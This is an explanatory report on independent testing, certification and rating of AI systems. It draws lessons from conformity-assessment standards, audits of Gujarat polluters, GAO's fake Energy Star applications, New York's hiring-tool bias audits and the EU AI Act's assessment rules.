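# Independent testing of AI systems and what a rating standard would need to cover

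## What testers, certifiers and accreditors do

Independent testing of an AI system means that someone other than its maker examines the system, or the company that makes it, and reports the findings. Governments, companies and civil-society groups have called for such testing of systems ranging from office chatbots to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Some also want the testing to produce a rating, such as a grade or score, that a buyer can understand at a glance.

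Demand for independent testing exists because buyers, such as hospitals or schools, cannot check a maker's claim that its AI system is safe. They rarely see how the maker built the system, and a week of trying it out will probably not reveal a fault that appears once in ten thousand conversations. People who buy kettles, toys and radio transmitters have much the same problem, and industry and governments have built institutions to deal with it. Specialists call the work of these institutions conformity assessment. Proposals for testing AI borrow heavily, and sometimes carelessly, from this work.

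### The terms

Bogen (2025) noted in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, that people discussing AI often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attacks on a system to expose its faults) interchangeably, and then expect different things from the same exercise. Conformity assessment, by contrast, has a fixed vocabulary, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define in their international standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020).

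Testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. It produces a finding, such as the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refused. The tester need not decide whether that share is high enough. An audit gathers information about a product, process or organisation and compares it with stated requirements. Under ISO/IEC 17000, those requirements are set before the audit, so an open-ended search for problems with a model does not count as one.

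Certification is a written statement by an independent body, the certifier, that a product or organisation meets a defined standard. It provides assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that a testing laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. Under these definitions, a company that makes AI can be certified, but only testers and certifiers can be accredited.

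A rating places a product on an ordered scale, by a grade, a number of stars or a score. A certificate needs one threshold. A rating needs several, and somebody has to defend each of them and show that a four-star product from one laboratory would also have earned four stars at another. (The proposed AI Assurance Levels are grades too, but they grade confidence in an audit's conclusions.)

ISO and IEC also sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, and a consultant working under the maker's control still counts as a first party. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser or a consumer group does. ISO/IEC 17000 also lists regulators as second parties, because they represent users. A third party has no user's interest in the product and is independent of the maker, in the sense that the maker doesn't control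 it, though the maker can pay it and usually does. Discussions of AI policy tend to use a simpler definition, which counts testing as third-party if the tester neither made the product nor is buying it, even if the tester is a government institute.

### The chain behind an ordinary certificate

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the bodies involved in certifying a product such as an electric coffee pot for an office kitchen.

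The scheme owner writes the rules on which products the scheme covers, what those products must achieve and how others will check them. A government agency, a trade association or even a certifier can own a scheme. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) owns the one for products in American workplaces, and the Environmental Protection Agency owns the one for the ENERGY STAR efficiency label. Mistakes in the rules carry through every later stage. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of an electrical-safety standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. The pot may still start a fire even if the laboratory measures perfectly and the certifier judges fairly.

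The testing laboratory applies the test method to samples of the pot and reports the data to the certifier. ISO/IEC 17025 sets out what makes a laboratory competent to do this. The certifier reviews the evidence, decides whether the pot meets the requirements and, if it does, issues the certificate. Certifiers of products work to ISO/IEC 17065, which is under revision. DIN, the German standards institute, took comments on the final draft, *Conformity assessment* (2026), until 28 October 2026. Certifiers of management systems, the routines an organisation uses to run part of its business, work to ISO/IEC 17021-1.

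The certifier's job often continues after the sale. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market, check them again and report every year. This follow-up, called surveillance, matters more for software than for appliances because a maker can change software after it is certified.

Accreditation bodies assess the competence and impartiality of laboratories and certifiers, and themselves work to ISO/IEC 17011. No higher body assesses them in the same way. As Carnahan and Phelps explain, an accreditation body declares its own conformity with 17011, which is a first-party statement, and similar bodies provide a further check through peer assessment. Since 1 January 2026, that peer review has fed into a single worldwide arrangement under Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit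 society that replaced two older international bodies. Members recognise one another's accreditations, so a test report from one country can count in another. Some governments add their own checks. OSHA recognises and audits its laboratories directly, and EU member states designate the certifiers that European law calls notified bodies.

Many products don't go through this system. The maker can instead issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, its own written statement that the product meets the requirements. According to Carnahan and Phelps, such declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, where the law penalises bad products, or where someone can remove bad products from the market. AI systems differ widely in how easily they can be withdrawn. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall a model once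 thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A laboratory also needs an agreed test method, and there has not been one for frontier models. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, acknowledged that technical standards for testing what these models can do were lacking and that different assessors' results were hard to compare. A certifier of coffee pots can rely on any accredited laboratory because they all follow the same method. Even if accreditation shows that two AI testers work carefully, it cannot make their results comparable without a shared method.

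### An AI certificate: ISO/IEC 42001

One AI certificate already has a standard, certifiers and accreditors behind it. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. ISO does not certify companies itself, according to its *Conformity assessment*, so a company has to find an outside certifier.

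Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American certifier, had issued it a 42001 certificate. Four months earlier, Schellman (2024) had become the first certifier accredited for 42001 by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Other certifiers have since gained accreditation for 42001, including BSI (2026), a British certifier accredited by American, British and Dutch bodies.

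These first certificates predate the AI-specific rules for certifiers, which ISO and IEC published in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). The rules supplement the general ones in 17021-1. ANAB's outline of its accreditation programme, *ISO/IEC 42001*, now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers.

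Several of the new rules concern conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them inspections. It may not outsource the certification work. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, 24 hours of training and some earlier experience of auditing management systems. One year is not much for judging a frontier developer, though audit team members may pool their technical knowledge. Until the end of 2027, a team leader may count information-security audits in place of AI audits.

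Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data, and decide whether it can do the audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This rule gives the certifier real power, but using it puts the certifier's fee at risk.

The auditors then examine the company's process. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides what its management system covers and sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It compares its safeguards with a reference list and may leave items out if it explains why in writing. It must assess how its systems, including their foreseeable misuse, could affect individuals and societies. Its managers then approve a plan and accept whatever risk remains. An auditor can find that the company skipped a step or kept no records. But the standard doesn't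 set a maximum error rate or list requests that a model must refuse, so a company can satisfy every clause and still release a model that behaves badly.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can have little connection to any product. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, industry guidance from the AIQI Consortium, the certificate can cover a single department of a larger organisation, and a new firm may be able to qualify before its business is fully operational.

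The certificate still has some value. A company that has decided who answers for each risk, and that expects auditors to return, seems more likely to catch a fault than one that has done neither. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, certification to 42001 can also form part of a wider scheme for certifying products under 17065. But buyers may misread the certificate as a verdict on a product, so ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to state on every certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Salesforce, the business-software company, nevertheless announced ISO 42001 "accreditation" for three of its AI offerings by name. Under 42001 a company earns certification, which covers the management behind the offerings.

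### Model, product and company

An assessor of AI can examine a model, a product or a company, and a result for one does not apply to the others. The model is the trained network alone. The product is the model plus its safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers, and its harness, which is the tools, memory, instructions and computing budget it runs with. The company is the organisation that builds or sells the product, including its procedures and staff.

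Frontier developers already make part of this distinction in their own testing. The Frontier Model Forum describes a procedure in which a developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they work. A model found to have a dangerous capability can still have effective safeguards.

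Tests of a model, tests of a product and audits of a company's management can give different results. Suppose a pharmacy chain buys an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The model alone does well in an examination on drug doses, but the maker has connected it to a database of leaflets that is two years out of date. The assistant repeats withdrawn advice, so the model passes and the product fails. The maker then updates the leaflets and adds a filter. The model alone tells anyone who asks how much of a painkiller is lethal, but the filter makes the assistant give a helpline number instead, so the product passes that test and the model fails. The maker keeps no record of its changes and has put nobody in charge of complaints, so it would fail a management audit even though its product passes. A competitor with thorough records and a 42001 certificate could still be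 selling an assistant that gets doses wrong.

### Four questions to ask of a scheme

A testing scheme should identify the model, product or company it tests, and the version. Bogen recommends that assessors disclose which version they examined, along with their methods and assumptions. The scheme should also identify the property it tests. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a quiz about pathogens, which may measure general knowledge of microbiology without measuring the ability to make a weapon. Specialists use the term "construct validity" for the match between a test and the property it is supposed to measure.

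Usually the maker pays the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditor (ANAB has a fee schedule), so each is paid by the party it examines. Independence also depends on how much control the developer has over the testing. Bogen's tests of independence include whether the developer decides which systems an outsider may examine, what questions the outsider may ask and how much of the findings others may see.

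An accreditor checks the body that issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and other accreditors check that accreditor. In other schemes, a government department or the scheme owner may check the testers, or no one may be assigned to do so.

The scheme owner decides how to express the result and when it lapses. A private report, a certificate and a grade give a buyer very different amounts of information. An AI product may run on a different model within months of passing a test, so an expiry date alone is not enough. The scheme owner also has to decide which changes to the product cancel the result. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully addresses how to keep performance consistent when a maker retrains a model or changes the underlying technology.

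## Three audit regimes whose results were measured

An auditor that depends on its client for fees may be lenient, but audit reports alone rarely show how often this happens. To find out, someone has to repeat the measurement or catch bad checks another way. Researchers did this at factories in western India. In the United States, government investigators applied for an energy-efficiency label with products that did not exist, and academics and state auditors examined a New York City law on AI hiring tools. Only the New York law deals with AI, and it doesn't cover frontier models, but all three cases are relevant to designing a testing scheme.

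### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states and has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit yearly audits, because government inspections seemed to be failing. An audit firm visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Normally, the plant chooses and pays the firm.

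The court tried to keep auditors honest. The regulator has to recertify each audit team every two years and can strike off a firm that files inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some readings. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

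In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 continued as before.

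The reform had four parts. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor that it had to use. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same outlet or chimney and by the same procedure. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not when. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

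Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Auditors under the old system had been misreporting on a large scale. For suspended particles in boiler smoke, they reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the backchecks found 59%. The auditors' readings also bunched just below the limit. About 73% of them fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the backchecks. Plants running just under the limit to save money can't explain this, because their backchecks would have bunched there too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

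The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the auditors' particle readings at the reformed plants still fell just below the limit, against 14% of the backchecks. Some audit firms worked at both groups of plants, and the same firm reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned it than where the plant had hired it. All these firms held the regulator's certificate, and their competence presumably didn't vary from one plant to the next, so how the firms were hired, paid and checked probably explains much of the false reporting.

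Pollution fell too, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, the researchers sampled emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). Nearly all the difference was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

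The regulator's past penalties help to explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalized after an honest report. Plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even though the regulator now had better information about them.

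The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and backchecks, because these parts of the reform began together. A bonus for accuracy started a year later, and reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so something else that happened then could have contributed.

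Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whatever the backchecks found. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. Their reasoning is plausible, but it means the Gujarat results are not evidence that one part, such as central payment, would work if a government copied it alone.

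The researchers tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### The Energy Star label

The American Energy Star label once had no outside auditors for most products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the label in 1992 to mark energy-efficient computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy later helped run it. By 2009, more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers qualified. To use the label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, filled in a form with its product's energy figures and certified that the product met the requirements. Some categories also required a test by an independent laboratory.

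GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, tried to cheat this system. They set up four companies that consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before any of their products had been approved. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

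One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, with the model name "Black Gold". The investigators had submitted it through an automated system, and because its energy figures looked plausible, EPA officials thought it likely that nobody had read the description. Another was an air cleaner, pictured on the company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best similar product on its list, but accepted the claim after the investigators confirmed the figure by email. Real companies found the invented manufacturers through Energy Star's website and wrote to ask about buying their products.

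Only four of the 20 products were in categories that required third-party confirmation. Officials rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. They also rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the testing body named in the application and learning that it had never tested the fan. An air cleaner was supposed to have a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing company. The investigators left the box for it blank and confirmed by email that the product met the standard, and nobody checked with the laboratory. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, came with a forged report from an invented laboratory, and the programme never ruled on it.

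So the requirement for outside testing worked when officials contacted the tester or insisted on seeing the certificate. They didn't need to repeat any measurements to catch these frauds, and for the air cleaner a phone call would have been enough.

GAO's test shows that a dishonest company could easily get the label. It can't show how many real products carried the label without deserving it, because the investigators invented all 20 products and did not examine the checks on products already on sale. The agencies relied heavily on manufacturers to test one another's products and report cheats, which sometimes worked. After competitors complained about how LG Electronics was testing some of its refrigerators, the Department of Energy later ordered LG to remove the label from some models.

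GAO also cites earlier findings by the magazine *Consumer Reports* and the Department of Energy's inspector general that manufacturers could use a product's computer controls to manipulate energy tests. An appliance could then use less electricity in the laboratory than in a kitchen, and even an honest laboratory might not detect the manipulation.

The EPA had begun planning independent tests for most categories in December 2009, before GAO published its report. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes the wider overhaul of standards and certification that followed the report, which she calls embarrassing. Since 2011, a manufacturer has needed test results from an EPA-recognised laboratory and approval from a recognised certifier to use the label. Certifiers also retest some of the labelled products on sale each year. These retests are a little like Gujarat's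 backchecks, because a good result on the first test is no longer final. GAO tested the old system, so its figures don't measure how well the new one works.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Many employers sort job applications with software that may favour one group of applicants over another. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

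#### What the audit computes

The law has the auditor calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, of each race or ethnicity, and of each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8.

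American enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can satisfy the city's audit requirement by publishing that number, although other laws against discrimination still apply to the employer.

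The ratio also depends heavily on who is in the data. Suppose another 20 people in the same example applied, left the question about sex blank and were all turned down. The ratio remains 0.8 if the auditor leaves them out, but if all 20 were women, the true selection rate for women was 40 out of 120 and the ratio was 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind was a serious problem in the published audits, and that many of the tools could breach the four-fifths rule once it was taken into account. The city's rules also let auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the audits Wright and colleagues read, this removed about a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups.

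When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at Holistic AI, a company that carries out such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can miss bias because it ignores how scores are spread above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten, no woman gets an interview.

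#### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched 391 employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops, warehouses or restaurants.

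In a longer search, from July 2023 to early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of it may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public register of audits, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers or auditors had also erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

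#### Who decides whether the law applies

These low counts do not prove that most employers were breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, based on practices that outsiders cannot see.

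It is also unclear whether the law covers a fully remote job at a company with offices both inside and outside New York. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says in its slides only that the answer depends on the facts.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer that has posted nothing may be ignoring the law, may have no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool is exempt. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

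The published audits were favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. However, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report from the same interviews that, in auditors' experience, many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market fell short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to post the audit.

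An employer with a bad audit result has a good reason not to publish it. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a much costlier discrimination case. Lawyers may well advise such an employer to withhold the result. Without seeing the unpublished audits, nobody can tell how much of the favourable pattern comes from this selection.

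#### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

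Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the complaints line told one test caller to raise the matter with the employer accused of breaking the law. The 32 companies in the city's own compliance check came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits, so the check could not have found companies that had posted nothing.

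Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, check audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint. The department said its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second argument is weak, since an agency that mostly waits for complaints, and loses most of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread.

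Enforcement may have changed since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), an alert to the law firm's clients, predicted more aggressive enforcement by the department, which had a new commissioner and more money and staff. The counts of published audits date from 2023 and 2024, and a new count might differ.

### Applying the results to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat arises just as easily between an AI company and an evaluator it hires. Some proposals for licensing AI verifiers would therefore have someone other than the developer assign them. But random yearly assignment may suit AI less well than it suited textile plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. An evaluator of a frontier AI developer probably needs more time for this than someone sampling wastewater.

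The backchecks would be harder to copy because most harms from AI, unlike pollutants, have no agreed unit of measurement. If an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre and an engineer using the same procedure soon afterwards finds 300, there is reason to doubt the auditor's report. But if one evaluator finds that a chatbot rarely manipulates its users and a second finds that it often does, they may have defined manipulation differently, asked different questions or given the model different tools, or the company may have updated the model between the two tests. A bonus for accuracy could therefore reward whoever guessed the second evaluator's method.

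Evaluators can get around this for some properties by fixing the version of the model, the questions and the rules for marking the answers. A second laboratory could then repeat a count of how many harmful requests the model refused, and a large discrepancy would be a reason to look at the first laboratory's work. The price is that the count covers only those requests. (An energy rating for AI would at least start from a physical unit.)

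The New York audits show that an agreed formula is not enough either. The ratio is easy to calculate, but it still changes with the choice of applicants, the missing answers and the cut-off. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules largely leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

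Auditors can also have trouble getting the evidence they need. Most employers lease hiring tools from software vendors, but the law places its duties on the employer. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. The same problem would arise if a law required a school to audit the chatbot it buys. The school could find an auditor, but the developer would have the evidence. A scheme for AI products needs to place the duty to cooperate on whoever holds the evidence.

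It also needs a rule on scope that outsiders can apply. Audits were missing in Gujarat too, where about 30% of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year and some claimed to be exempt. But the researchers could calculate that percentage because they knew what each plant made and how much wastewater it discharged, which determined whether it was eligible. Nobody can calculate the same figure for New York. A rule that covered every tool sold for screening applicants, however much weight an employer gave it, would include some harmless software but would let anyone count the missing audits. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central repository of audits, which would have saved them much of their search and preserved the old results.

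If makers can commission a rating privately and choose whether to publish it, buyers will see mostly good grades, much as New Yorkers saw mostly ratios above 0.8. The scheme owner can prevent this by publishing every result, or at least the name of every product that entered and did not finish.

GAO's approach is the easiest to reuse because it does not require an agreed unit of harm. A scheme owner could hire investigators to apply for an AI rating with an invented chatbot and a forged laboratory report, and see whether anyone calls the laboratory to verify the report.

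## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for a hiring tool's training data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, but lets the maker decide whether its own tool meets them. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent audit of hiring tools but sets no result that a tool must achieve. The Act requires an outside assessor for only a few of the systems it classes as high-risk. A government checks these assessors, as under European product law.

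### How governments designate assessors

Most notified bodies, the outside assessors under European law, are private companies. A company that wants to become one applies to its country's notifying authority, a public body that checks its competence and independence, designates it, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the procedure in Articles 28 to 31. Applicants usually rely on accreditation, in which case the Commission and other governments have two weeks to object. If an applicant submits other evidence instead, they have two months.

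A notified body may not help design or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. It also needs enough staff who understand the technology. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate, and it can withdraw the designation itself if the national authority fails to act. By contrast, the accreditors at the top of the ISO/IEC 42001 certification chain review one another.

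Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, introduced a list of codes for these kinds. Some codes stand for a use, such as emotion recognition, and others for a technology, such as systems that process audio. One code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, normally chooses and pays the notified body, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. The 2026 amendments change who chooses the body for some large companies. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of any outside assessment that the Act requires. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately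 if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly. The EU arrangement includes only one of the Gujarat reforms, the assignment of assessors, and it will apply mainly to biometric systems because few other systems on this list need an outside assessor.

### Which systems need an outside body

The Act uses two annexes to define high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system falls under Annex I if it is either a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

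Article 43 lets most providers of Annex III systems do their own conformity assessment. Its second paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, prescribes "internal control" for every listed use except biometrics. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the steps from Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that it developed the system as the documentation describes. In ISO/IEC 17000 terms, this is a first-party assessment. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers therefore needs no outside assessor.

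Biometric systems are the exception, including those that identify people at a distance, sort them by biometric traits or infer their emotions. The provider's options depend on harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. The law presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that has applied the standards in full can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it generally has to use a notified body. A public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

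Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law, so a notified body that examines a medical device also examines the AI inside it. But an AI component doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments keep that option, provided the manufacturer also applies standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements. Fewer systems will therefore need an outside assessor once harmonised standards are available.

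A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. Employers in New York make a similar judgment, but under the EU Act the provider must write down its reasoning before sale, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Outsiders can therefore count the companies that declared themselves exempt, though not those that never registered.

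The Commission may extend compulsory outside assessment to the other Annex III uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments.

### From technical file to CE mark

Suppose a company sells software that infers from customers' voices whether they are distressed, so that a bank's call centre can transfer distressed callers to experienced staff. This is emotion recognition. If the high-risk rules already apply and no harmonised standard covers the software, the company needs a notified body.

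The company starts by compiling a technical file on the software's purpose, design, training data, test results, risks and human oversight. It also sets up a quality management system for developing the software and monitoring it after sale. If the software uses another firm's speech model, the Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching this duty. Firms that publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. New York's law does not require such an agreement.

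The company then applies to a notified body with the right codes. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can inspect the training and test data where necessary, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's are unconvincing. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the software meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years, or up to five for AI in Annex I products.

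After receiving the certificate, the company signs a declaration of conformity, registers the software in the EU database and adds the CE mark, which shows that the product meets EU requirements. The notified body's identification number appears beside the mark. A self-assessed hiring tool carries the same mark without a number, so a buyer who doesn't know about the number could easily assume that an outsider had examined both products. The mark has no grades, so software that barely meets the requirements looks the same as software that far exceeds them.

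After the sale, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically. The software needs a new assessment if the company makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the company did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Adapting the software to regional accents does not count if it follows a plan set out in the technical file. Selling it to insurers to spot callers who may be lying would count, because the purpose is new. Replacing the speech model would count if the company had not planned for it and the change affected compliance with, for example, the Act's accuracy requirement.

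If a notified body assessed the system, the provider must tell that body in advance about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. A provider that assessed its own system makes that decision alone.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments delayed those for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were delays in the harmonised standards and in setting up the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. They told the Commission to have standards and other support ready in time for the new dates.

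Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same model are also exempt. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes, although few software companies go long without changing a product significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

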